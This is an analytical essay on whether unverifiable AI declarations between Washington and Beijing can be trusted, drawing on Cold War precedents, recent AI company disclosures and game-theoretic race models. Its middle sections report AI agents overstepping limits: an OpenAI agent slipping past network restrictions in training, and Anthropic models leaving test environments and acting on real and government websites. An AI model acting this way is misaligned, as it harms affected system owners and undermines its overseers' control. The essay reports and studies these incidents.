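Washington and Beijing have had direct telephone lines since 1998, but the main problem has often been getting someone to answer. Lim and Kok recall that calls went unanswered after the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing. American diplomats again struggled to reach Chinese officials after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

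The closest precedent for a notice that admits an AI accident is the American explanation for bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. A month after the bombing, an American envoy went to Beijing and explained in detail how planners using outdated maps had chosen the wrong building. The explanation was probably true and it embarrassed the United States, but the Chinese government, which had already suspended several kinds of talks with Washington, said it was not convincing. The United States later agreed to pay $28 million for the damage, but Beijing still did not accept the explanation.

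The planned AI channel could make it easier to find the right official, but a government may again choose not to answer, either because it is unsure what to say or because it wants to show displeasure.

### How the arguments fare

Belief in these cases seems to have depended largely on what else the receiver could see:

| Statement | What outsiders could observe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet denials about biological weapons | Little beyond the Sverdlovsk outbreak until 1989 | Washington doubted them, and they were false |
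| Soviet weapons are returning to Russia | Some of the movement | Observers largely accepted it, and it was apparently true |
| Russia is destroying those warheads | Very little | The two sides still disagree |
| China has only a few kilograms of civil plutonium | Buildings, but not quantities | Suspicion grew after the reports stopped |
| The embassy bombing was an accident | The damage, but not the intention | Beijing rejected it, though it was probably true |

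The Soviet Union's returns under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) favour the sceptics. It filed them as an innocent state would, which is what sceptics would expect of a hostile state. About four in ten parties to the BWC, most of them presumably innocent, file nothing. If innocent states file 60% of the time and guilty ones always do, a return is 0.6 times as likely to come from a given innocent state as from a given guilty one, which makes it slight evidence of guilt. That comparison is too crude, because many of the states that don't file are short of staff or expertise. A rival judging a great power would compare it with other great powers, and if all of those file, the ratio is close to 1 and a return is almost no evidence either way.

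But people cared when China stopped reporting its plutonium, which is hard for sceptics to explain if the reports carried no information. Analysts evidently thought that a state with nothing to hide was more likely to keep reporting.

The evidence for the argument from reputation is mixed. The Soviet lie did lasting damage, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that the State Department was still raising concerns about Russian biological research in 2025. According to the same report, China had also failed to disclose details of its own biological work. But the punishment for the Soviet lie came late and fell mainly on later governments. In the earlier calculation, certain discovery after two years deterred lies worth up to 4.3 periods of trust. If discovery takes fourteen and a half years, the limit falls to about 0.02 periods. Soviet leaders also had little trust to lose on this subject,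 because Washington already suspected them.

Audience costs had even less effect. While the Soviet state controlled the press, its citizens had little chance of learning that their leaders had lied. That had begun to change by August 1990, when Zenova used a Moscow newspaper article, *Military Secret* (1990), to demand that the authorities investigate the Sverdlovsk outbreak. But Gorbachev had left office by the time Russia admitted to the weapons programme.

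### Lies and successes missing from the record

Historians can count only the lies that somebody discovered, so any estimate of the share of declarations that were false is unreliable. The support unit holds more than 2,300 BWC returns, and the Soviet Union can have sent only about five before it collapsed. If those were the only seriously false ones, about 0.2% of all returns would be false, but others may have gone undiscovered. If investigators had exposed 20 false returns, for example, the total would probably be about 40 if each had a 0.5 chance of being discovered, and about 200 if the chance was 0.1. We cannot tell from the record which is closer, because calculating that chance requires knowing how many lies nobody found.

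States may have lied more in recent years than we know, because some lies have not had time to come out. If every lie lasted as long as the Soviet one, nobody would yet know about any that began after mid-2012.

The historical record also leaves out successes. If a government reads a rival's declaration and decides not to start a weapons programme, historians have no crisis to study and perhaps no document recording the decision. Reporters write about the call that nobody answered in 1999, but seldom about a routine call that cleared up a misunderstanding. A true denial is also hard to confirm, even decades later, so the sender rarely gets credit for it. The missing successes make unverified declarations look less useful than they were, while the undiscovered lies make them look more honest. There is no reason to think that these two errors cancel out.

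The known lies are also a poor guide to possible lies about AI, because most concealed much larger operations. The Soviet programme needed dozens of sites, a test island and thousands of workers, and it may have caused a deadly outbreak in a large city, yet outsiders took more than fourteen years to get a witness from near the top. A false statement about a new training method could involve a dozen people and no special buildings. Few lies that small have been exposed, perhaps because governments seldom told them, or perhaps because nobody found out.

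## What unverified declarations about AI have been worth so far

A false statement about AI may not stay hidden for decades, because most developers sell what they build, and customers and competitors then examine it. Since January 2025, companies and governments have made several statements about AI work that nobody else could confirm at the time. They include the announcement of a pause, an admission of accidents and a denial, though none was a formal notice to a rival state.

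### DeepSeek's training costs

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. People soon noticed that DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underlying R1, put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, far less than observers thought American laboratories spent on comparable models. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value because investors feared that AI might need far fewer of its chips.

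DeepSeek calculated its published figure of about $5.6 million by multiplying about 2.79 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It wrote in its report that this covered only the final training of V3, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out what DeepSeek had paid for thousands of Nvidia chips and other infrastructure, according to *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, from Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. DeepSeek had reportedly bought 10,000 chips of one older type, which even at $10,000 each would have cost $100 million, about 18 times the published figure. But the Stanford centre thought DeepSeek had disclosed too little for anyone to accuse it of understating its costs.

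Outsiders could test whether the figure was plausible, because DeepSeek had published the model. For each fragment of text, training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter in use (a parameter is one of the model's adjustable numbers). V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek said it had trained the model on 14.8 trillion fragments, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. To finish in the declared hours, each chip would have had to perform about 330 trillion operations a second. This is about a third of its rated speed in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, which is a normal rate. The declared figures were therefore consistent with each other, but only DeepSeek knew how much text it had used and how many failed attempts had come first.

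DeepSeek stood to gain customers and prestige by looking efficient, and China gained an argument that American export controls were failing. Some of the doubts concerned *distillation*, training one model on the answers of another. If DeepSeek had distilled American models, others had paid part of the real cost. But when Fortune (2025) asked OpenAI about evidence of this, the company declined to give details, so outsiders could not check the accusation either.

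The NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models in an advisory dated 8 September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The advisory calls DeepSeek's stated training cost "misleading" because it omits the true cost of distilled data. The evidence on this point is weaker than it looks. The agencies allege that DeepSeek used twelve named American models to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of them, including GPT-5, were released after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, which DeepSeek issued under the same names. Still, GPT-5 could not have lowered the cost of a training run in 2024, because it was not released until August 2025.

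DeepSeek's original cost figure was probably about right for the narrow thing it measured, but many people took it for the cost of the whole project. It changed people's beliefs a lot for an unverified number, mainly because it came with a very good model. Anyone could download R1 and see that DeepSeek was close behind the American leaders. A sender reporting an algorithmic advance can sometimes prove its ability in this way, but a sender that says it has stopped work has nothing similar to show.

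### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent doing a search task in training found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. It was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

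OpenAI stopped that training run. On 25 September it announced that it was also pausing all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It would resume once it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had "subsequently decided" on this wider pause.

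Even the length of the pause is hard to establish from outside. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates it from 20 September to 1 October, or 11 days. But if only one run stopped on the 20th and the rest continued until the announcement, the full pause lasted six days. ChatGPT and the paid service for developers worked normally throughout, so customers would not have noticed the pause.

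Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that on 28 September OpenAI postponed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Delaying a product costs money, and outsiders can see whether it has gone on sale, but they could not tell whether this model had failed a safety test or was unfinished for some other reason.

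OpenAI had reasons other than caution to announce a pause. Condon (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that lawmakers and technical experts were pressing the laboratories to slow down. The company was also short of computing power. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing a voluntary pause with staff. A developer that needs its chips to serve customers gives up less by pausing training. There is no evidence that this was OpenAI's motive, but an outsider could not rule it out.

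There is better evidence that OpenAI's earlier pause was a sacrifice, although it too comes from the company. The August version of OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which the company updated in September, describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on models it intended to release. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to research and said its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. It was also still holding back its largest planned run. A rival could have responded to that hold, but could no longer have matched the two-week halt, which had ended before OpenAI described it.

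Academics who commented on OpenAI's delayed release generally welcomed it but wanted more than the company's word. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight of such decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more sceptical, saying that the more AI companies talked about slowing down, the less change followed.

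Even a confirmed pause of 11 days would have been weak evidence about intentions. In the earlier example, a benign sender lost 1.5 from a six-month pause and gained 2 from being believed, while a hostile sender lost 7 and gained 6. If the loss is proportional to the length of the pause, they would lose only about 0.1 and 0.4 over 11 days. Both types would accept that loss in order to be believed, so both would pause.

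The Beijing newspaper reported the pause as fact, citing China's state broadcaster and OpenAI's own document, and treated it as a warning about AI agents that exceed their instructions. A Chinese reader could believe all of this without concluding that the United States had become less of a threat. President Trump's remarks made that conclusion harder to draw. Condon reports that after agreeing with Xi to share information on AI dangers, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and meant to keep its lead over China.

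One company's pause did not bind the others either. After the August halt, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. There is no public sign that any Chinese laboratory slowed in response to either pause. A few days before the September announcement, Harjani had told Lim and Kok that an alert system would do little to reduce competition, since companies on both sides would keep seeking an advantage.

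### Anthropic's admissions

Anthropic has admitted accidents both before and after the people affected could have found out for themselves. An admission is most believable when those affected have not noticed the accident. In July and August 2026, Anthropic reviewed the records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had left the test environment and reached real systems. According to 北京商报, two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

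In a September reassessment of such incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its models' behaviour had been misaligned, meaning it departed from what their developers wanted. It judged the behaviour narrow in scope and unlikely in ordinary use. It also published a transcript for others to analyse, which let outsiders check the part of the account that Anthropic had chosen.

The next disclosure came late, on 9 October, when Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. It called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. One incident, in July, involved a police website, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic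 reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

Readers can reasonably believe that these incidents happened. The judgement that they did little harm and the implied claim that there were no others are more doubtful. For example, OpenAI disclosed incidents in September, but Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had also tried and failed to break into an Education Department website. Condon wrote that OpenAI had not confirmed this. So outsiders can sometimes find an incident that the developer has not acknowledged, at least when an agent has left traces on someone else's computers.

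Anthropic's report was embarrassing, but it also partly served the company's interest. OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents two weeks earlier, which made silence riskier, and state law penalises some false statements about serious incidents. Amodei was also campaigning for slower development, and examples of models exceeding their instructions supported his case. A Chinese official who already distrusted that campaign could accept every incident in the report and still see the report as part of an effort to restrain competitors.

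### The copying accusation and China's denial

In their advisory of 8 September, the agencies made a much larger claim than the one about DeepSeek's costs. They accused the six Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They described copying as the core of the firms' development strategy, named the American models involved, and explained how the firms had supposedly used intermediaries to get round restrictions on access from China.

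China replied the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to its own technological strength, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). The commerce ministry also called the charges groundless, but defended distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Chen and Li (2026) complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times, that the advisory offered no evidence.

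The ministry's two arguments do not fit together well, because if the firms copied nothing, it hardly matters whether copying is normal. One day was also too short to examine six companies' records, so Beijing would almost certainly have issued the same denial whether or not the accusation was true. The denial should therefore have done little to change how likely an American analyst thought the accusation was.

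The accusers had motives of their own. A research centre at Fudan University in China argued that Washington had used the issue of distillation to unite its executive agencies and Congress behind a shared agenda. The advisory could also help to justify further restrictions on Chinese firms. The agencies addressed it largely to American companies, advising them to detect suspicious accounts, share what they learned and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers. Altering the answers is a small deception aimed at a rival's developers, and a Chinese firm that discovered it would have one more reason to distrust what American companies said.

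Anthropic separately accused seven laboratories based in China of running such campaigns against its models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic nor the agencies measured how much China's wider AI industry depends on copying. The two accusations are probably not independent. The developers hold the records of who used their models, so the agencies may have learned much of what they know from the companies that say they were copied.

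Neither statement seems to have persuaded the other side, but the two governments kept talking. Washington proposed the incident channel only 12 days after the advisory. Chen, the consultant who expected substance to follow trust, told Lim and Kok that later meetings could discuss distillation. For now, each government can dispute what the other says about its AI firms and still see some use in hearing about an accident.

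### How far companies have kept their promises

A few incidents cannot show how reliable AI companies are in general. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked more systematically at 16 companies that had made eight voluntary commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The commitments covered subjects such as testing models, sharing information about risks and protecting *model weights*, the stored numbers that make up a trained model.

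They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched each company's blog posts, technical papers, policies and other documents for evidence up to the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on a question if its own published material showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 questions), and Apple scored lowest, at 13%, although it had signed only in July 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, and companies that had signed earlier tended to score higher. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

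These scores measure published evidence of compliance, which may differ a good deal from compliance itself. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and they accept that a company may have kept a promise without saying so. This is most likely for security, because explaining exactly how a company guards its models would help thieves. A company could also publish a policy and then ignore it. The 47% missing from the average is therefore not a rate of broken promises, and OpenAI's 83% is not the share of its public statements that are true.

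The low score on model weights matters more to a rival state than the average score does. Beijing and Washington both want to know whether a dangerous model could be stolen, and companies published least on this question. A rival therefore cannot tell a company that protects its weights from one that does not.

The wording of the commitments adds to the uncertainty. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 made promises about models more powerful than any then released. By September, the White House had changed the wording for new signatories to cover models more powerful than the company's own best. A company could therefore have kept its word without changing an existing product. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a precise goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, and that companies report on their progress, for example after six months.

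Voluntary cooperation can also stop without anyone formally breaking a promise. In September 2026, Chen and Li cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to give its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for pre-release testing. The White House commitments included outside testing but did not name the British institute. According to the same report, some people in the British government feared that American companies were going along with a more protectionist administration. If so, how open a developer is with foreigners depends partly on its own government, whatever the developer has promised.

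### From public statements to notices between states

Apart from the two governments' exchange over copying, these were statements by companies to customers, investors, regulators and the public. The companies' public admissions have mostly proved true, but none of those audiences would see a private message to Beijing, so this record is weak evidence of whether a government would tell a rival the truth in confidence.

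Companies and governments also have different reasons to mislead. DeepSeek gained from seeming to do a great deal with very little, while a hostile government offering reassurance would want to seem slow or harmless. Evidence about whether companies exaggerate their achievements therefore doesn't show how often states would make false denials.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had worked at OpenAI, drew a similar line between domestic and international audiences in late 2024. He argued in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that voluntary commitments could be read as attempts to show that AI development was benign, but had not yet made that credible, even at home. By his standard, outsiders should be confident that a developer's statements are both accurate and complete. They should also expect to see a change of plan early enough to respond,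 and none of the statements above comes close to giving them that assurance.

Company statements are better evidence about the relay problem, because Washington would depend on the same companies for anything it told Beijing. OpenAI's staff learned of the 20 September escape within 18 minutes, but the public heard about it five days later. On the day of the escape, Bessent was telling reporters in New York about the proposed notification mechanism. If a Chinese official had asked him that day whether any American model had just escaped its restrictions, he could have said in good faith that he knew of none. In the police website case, even Anthropic did not know for weeks. A government cannot promise its rival an alert within hours if its developers sometimes need two months to notice an incident.

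DeepSeek's figure and OpenAI's pause also suggest that narrow wording may be a more common fault in AI notices than lying. DeepSeek counted one training run, and OpenAI paused work on its "most capable" models, a group it defined itself. A government could likewise say truthfully that no laboratory was training a "frontier" model to attack power grids while one fine-tuned a slightly smaller model to do it. Such a notice is safer than a lie because the sender can defend the wording if the facts come out. Receivers would do well to consider what a notice omits before they consider whether it is true.

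Brundage's main proposal for catching false statements is to pay people who expose them, wherever they work. In the earlier example of a secret run known to a dozen people, suppose a reward raised each person's chance of revealing it from 1% to 5%. The chance of exposure would rise from 11% to 46%, and the penalty needed to deter a lie worth 6 would fall from 53 to 13. He acknowledges that rewards could also attract false reports and endanger whistleblowers, particularly in military work.

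Inspection by outsiders has already begun on a small scale. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, that four organisations would assess its models and safeguards, with arrangements for them to work on site, talk to employees and publish their findings. Assessors with enough access could confirm a future pause at OpenAI and the date it began. But Beijing would still have to trust assessors OpenAI had agreed to admit, and would learn nothing from them about the other American laboratories.

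## Whether a believed notice calms a rival or alarms it

A notice reassures a rival only if the rival believes it and fears the sender less as a result. If Beijing trusted the assessors at OpenAI, and they confirmed that the company had found a much better way to train its models, Beijing would believe the notice but might speed up its own programme because of it.

In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), Moscow hoped that the United States would think itself far behind and give up the race. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the United States responded by building missiles as fast as it could. By 1961, when it learned that its estimates were wrong, the United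 States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The buildup was also a response to Sputnik, the first satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957 on a rocket designed as a long-range missile.

A mistaken belief about AI could have a similar effect. Patell and Guest point out that a perceived American lead could tempt rivals into preventive action even if a decisive advantage is technically impossible. They add that rivals might develop AI more recklessly to keep up.

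### When a notice changes the receiver's decision

Suppose a receiver will speed up its own programme if it thinks the chance that the sender is hostile is above 0.25. It starts at 0.35, so it will speed up unless something lowers its estimate. To prevent this, a notice must reduce the odds that the sender is hostile from 0.54 (0.35/0.65) to 0.33 (0.25/0.75) or less. By Bayes' rule, it can do so only if hostile senders give such a notice at most about 62% as often as benign ones.

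If benign senders give the notice 95% of the time, hostile ones can therefore give it no more than about 59% of the time. Suppose they give it 57% of the time. In 10,000 such situations, the receiver would see this:

| | From hostile senders | From benign senders | Total | Chance that the sender is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1,995 | 6,175 | 8,170 | 0.24 |
| Silence | 1,505 | 325 | 1,830 | 0.82 |
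| All cases | 3,500 | 6,500 | 10,000 | 0.35 |

The receiver's estimate starts at 0.35. A notice lowers it to 0.244, just enough to keep the receiver from speeding up, and silence raises it to 0.822. The receiver hears a notice 81.7% of the time and silence 18.3% of the time, so the average estimate remains 0.35 (0.817 × 0.244 + 0.183 × 0.822). Because this average must equal the starting estimate, a notice can reassure the receiver only if silence raises the estimate.

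The receiver now speeds up in 18% of cases instead of always. But almost a quarter of the notices that calm it come from hostile senders, and 5% of benign senders alarm it by sending no notice.

If the notice were slightly weaker, with hostile senders giving it 65% as often as benign ones, the estimate would fall from 0.35 to 0.26 and the receiver would still speed up. Partial reassurance may be enough, as Patell and Guest argue, but only if it lowers the estimate far enough to change the receiver's decision.

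### What silence means

A sender that its rival already trusts has less to gain from notices. Suppose the receiver initially puts the probability that the sender is hostile at 0.20, too low for it to speed up. On the same figures, a notice lowers that estimate to 0.13 and doesn't change the receiver's behavior, but silence raises it to 0.68 and makes the receiver speed up. Once the receiver expects notices, they can only hurt this sender. The receiver still benefits from the practice, because about two-thirds of silent senders are hostile.

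Silence is less alarming if benign senders are often silent too. Suppose benign senders give the notice 60% of the time and hostile ones 36%. Hostile senders are still 60% as likely to give it as benign ones, so a notice still lowers the receiver's estimate that the sender is hostile from 0.35 to 0.24. But silence now raises that estimate only to 0.46, and the receiver hears a notice in just 52% of cases. A loose reporting rule therefore makes silence less alarming but reassures the rival less often. Washington and Beijing have not published a definition of an AI incident, so neither can currently infer much from a month without alerts.

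### Why silence does not force everyone to speak

A well-known argument in economics, from Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) and Sanford Grossman's work of the same year, suggests that silence should be self-defeating. Suppose an inspector certifies each laboratory's safety on a scale from 1 to 5, with every score equally likely, and the laboratory chooses whether to show the certificate. If nobody showed one, a rival would assume a score of 3, so laboratories with a 4 or a 5 would show theirs. The average among the silent laboratories would then be 2, so those with a 3 would show theirs as well. That would lower the average to 1.5, and laboratories with a 2 would show theirs too. In the end, only laboratories with a 1 have no reason to show their certificates, and the rival correctly assumes the worst of any laboratory that stays silent. Economists call this *unravelling*.

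The argument holds only if nobody can fake a certificate. Otherwise, a laboratory that scored 1 can claim a 5. The rival then has no reason to believe the claim, so laboratories that did score 5 gain nothing by making it, and the unravelling never starts.

Silence was alarming in the threshold example for a different reason. There, 43% of hostile senders preferred silence to a lie, presumably because they feared exposure. If every hostile sender lied, the only silent senders would be benign ones that were confused or secretive, and silence would be reassuring. A shrewd hostile sender would then sometimes stay silent to look benign. The meaning of silence therefore depends on the penalties for lying, and where those are weak, a rival can infer little from it.

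Unravelling can fail even when statements are verifiable. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, review several reasons, and three of them apply well to AI:

- Disclosure may be costly, as it is for a laboratory that can prove an advance only by giving its method away.
- A seller may avoid testing its product so that nobody can demand the results. A government that expected questions about training runs might likewise prefer not to ask its laboratories.
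- A seller with good news may keep it back, because speaking today would make silence harder to explain later. A benign government has the same reason not to begin monthly denials.

Jin and colleagues then removed these obstacles in a laboratory. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or skip. The receiver earned more for guessing the number accurately, and the sender earned more when the guess was high. Senders should have reported every number except perhaps 1, but they also skipped some higher numbers. After a skip, most receivers guessed too high, which gave senders with middling numbers less reason to report. Telling receivers the average reported number did not help, but telling them how often senders had reported each number improved their guesses and led senders to report more.

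A receiver of AI notices that made this mistake would end up too trusting. Suppose it lowers its estimate of the probability that a sender is hostile from 0.35 to 0.24 after a notice, but leaves it at 0.35 after silence. Its average estimate would be 0.26, although 35% of senders are hostile. Intelligence analysts are probably more suspicious of silence than volunteers are. But they can hardly use the remedy that worked in the laboratory, because nobody can tell them how often hostile governments stay silent.

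The unravelling argument would regain some force if outsiders could confirm what a laboratory said. In their paper on pacing, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before they release a model, for example through an embedded evaluator such as METR. If several laboratories admitted such evaluators, outsiders would start to see another laboratory's refusal as a sign of a bad score. But the notice would then be checkable, because the evaluators' reports would be evidence.

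### What knowing a rival's progress does to a race

A rival that receives a report of an advance learns mainly about the sender's ability. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies how such knowledge affects the risk of disaster when teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team in the model has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its *enmity*, so for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is worth the same as a disaster.

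For two teams, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | µ | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In this model, it is always safest for teams to know nothing about capabilities. A team that knows nothing expects to win half the time anyway, and if it won, it would face the risk it had taken. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks, so the danger comes from races in which both teams are weak.

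If the teams know each other's capability, the danger comes from close races. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the laggard would cut its own safety to just under 0.2 to overtake it, because a 20% chance of success is better than nothing. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3, at which point the laggard could overtake it only by abandoning all precautions. This leaves a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader could be completely safe without being overtaken.

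Openness about progress therefore lowers the risk only if enmity is moderate and capability matters little compared with cutting corners. In the table's other cases, it raises the risk or leaves it unchanged.

The team with the higher score always wins in that model. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck by adding *decisiveness*, which measures how much a given lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 2, a lead of 0.2 gives a 60% chance of winning, and at 10 it gives 88%. They find that states are safer knowing each other's capability when decisiveness is low, but safer knowing only their own when decisiveness and enmity are both high. In the case they plot, with an enmity of 0.9, this switch happens at a decisiveness of about 6.

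This is because states gain less by cutting corners when luck matters more. States that know they are evenly matched then quickly restore their precautions, while a weak state that cannot see its rival's position keeps cutting corners.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness is low early in a field and rises as success begins to look achievable. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and taking more risks. If AI follows this pattern, true reports of progress are most dangerous late in the race, when concern for reputation also does least to prevent false ones.

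They illustrate the effects of openness with two more cases. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, then launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and five more by 1990, without provoking a race. But these cases don't test the model, because they differ in much besides secrecy. South Africa, for instance, had no close competitor of its own size.

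Both models also assume that the states' information is true and that neither state chooses what to reveal. An uncheckable notice informs only the receiver and may be false. The models therefore apply best to an exchange of notices that both sides fully believe.

The models' results are more encouraging for notices of intentions. Enmity measures how much a state would mind its rival winning, and a state that believes its rival is benign should mind less. Lower enmity never raises the risk in either model. In the table, halving enmity when µ is 1 cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 56% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities. But both models give the two sides the same enmity, so these figures apply only if each side reassures the other.

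### Whether a laggard gives up or gambles

Khrushchev's boast rested on the assumption that a rival who felt far behind would give up. *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports this, because a rival that knows it is far behind gains little by cutting corners. Companies sometimes reason the same way, and *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists scaring off cautious competitors among their reasons for announcing a success.

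Other work suggests that the effect of a believed notice depends on how hostile the two sides are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard will hold off using a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader, provided that hostility is only moderate or the laggard's abilities are weak. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier version of that model, in which a wider gap makes the race safer when hostility is low but more dangerous when it is high. In Roussel and colleagues' model, confidence that superintelligence is possible can make the laggard desperate and the leader overconfident. A report of a major advance would probably increase that confidence.

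A recent experiment also suggests that a rival who believes it is behind may gamble. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. Chinese models are only slightly behind American ones and the two governments deeply distrust each other, so Beijing seems more likely to speed up than to give up if it believes a notice of an American advance.

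### When news of a pause encourages waiting

A believed notice of a pause should calm a rival, because the sender is not getting stronger during the pause. But it may not persuade the rival to pause as well. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that race until they stop for good. Each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. The news is never false, but a firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether the other is still racing or has already stopped. Each firm also fears that the other is the type that will never stop.

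The firms can stop in two ways. One can stop first and hope the other follows when it hears, or both can stop on an agreed date. Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because the other firm follows sooner, but it makes an agreed date less attractive, because each firm loses little by racing past the date until it hears that the other has stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh's example shows how this can go wrong. If time is measured in years, racing carries a 63% chance of disaster each year, and each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other would ever stop.

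| Average delay before news of a stop arrives | What can happen |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 years | Both firms may stop on an agreed date, or both may race |
| Between about 7 months and 2.3 years | Both race until disaster |
| Less than about 7 months | A firm gains by stopping first |

Such low trust is enough only because disaster is so likely. The middle row is the worrying one, because better communication there destroys an agreement that would otherwise have held. A believed notice of a pause is a form of fast news, so it helps most if it arrives very soon after the pause begins. A notice the receiver only half believes would do less to make stopping first worthwhile.

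### The four kinds of notice compared

If the receiver fully believes a notice, the four kinds are likely to affect it differently:

| Notice | What could calm the receiver | What could alarm it |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting an accident | The intrusion was not an attack | The sender has a powerful model that it cannot fully control |
| Reporting an advance | The lead is smaller than the receiver feared | The sender is ahead, and a better method exists |
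| Announcing a run | The purpose is harmless | A stronger model is on its way |
| Declaring a pause or denying an activity | The sender is not gaining strength in that way | Any later silence |

Admitting an accident usually helps most in the short term, because the receiver may be deciding within hours whether to retaliate. If a Chinese ministry believed that an American model had broken into its network by accident, it would have less reason to strike back. It would also learn that American models can do this, and might put more effort into its defences and its own models.

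A report of an advance is the least reassuring kind of notice, even when it is true. It can calm a receiver that had imagined something worse, as an honest Soviet missile count might have done in 1957. Otherwise it makes the sender look stronger but no friendlier. The receiver also learns that a better method can be found, and any detail about which part of training has improved narrows the search.

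Announcing a training run can calm a rival or alarm it, because the announcement tells the rival about both the run's purpose and the capability it will produce. A rival that already knew about the run from its spies learns only the purpose, so an announcement it believes should calm it. A rival that didn't know about the run also learns that a stronger model is coming, and may try to finish its own first.

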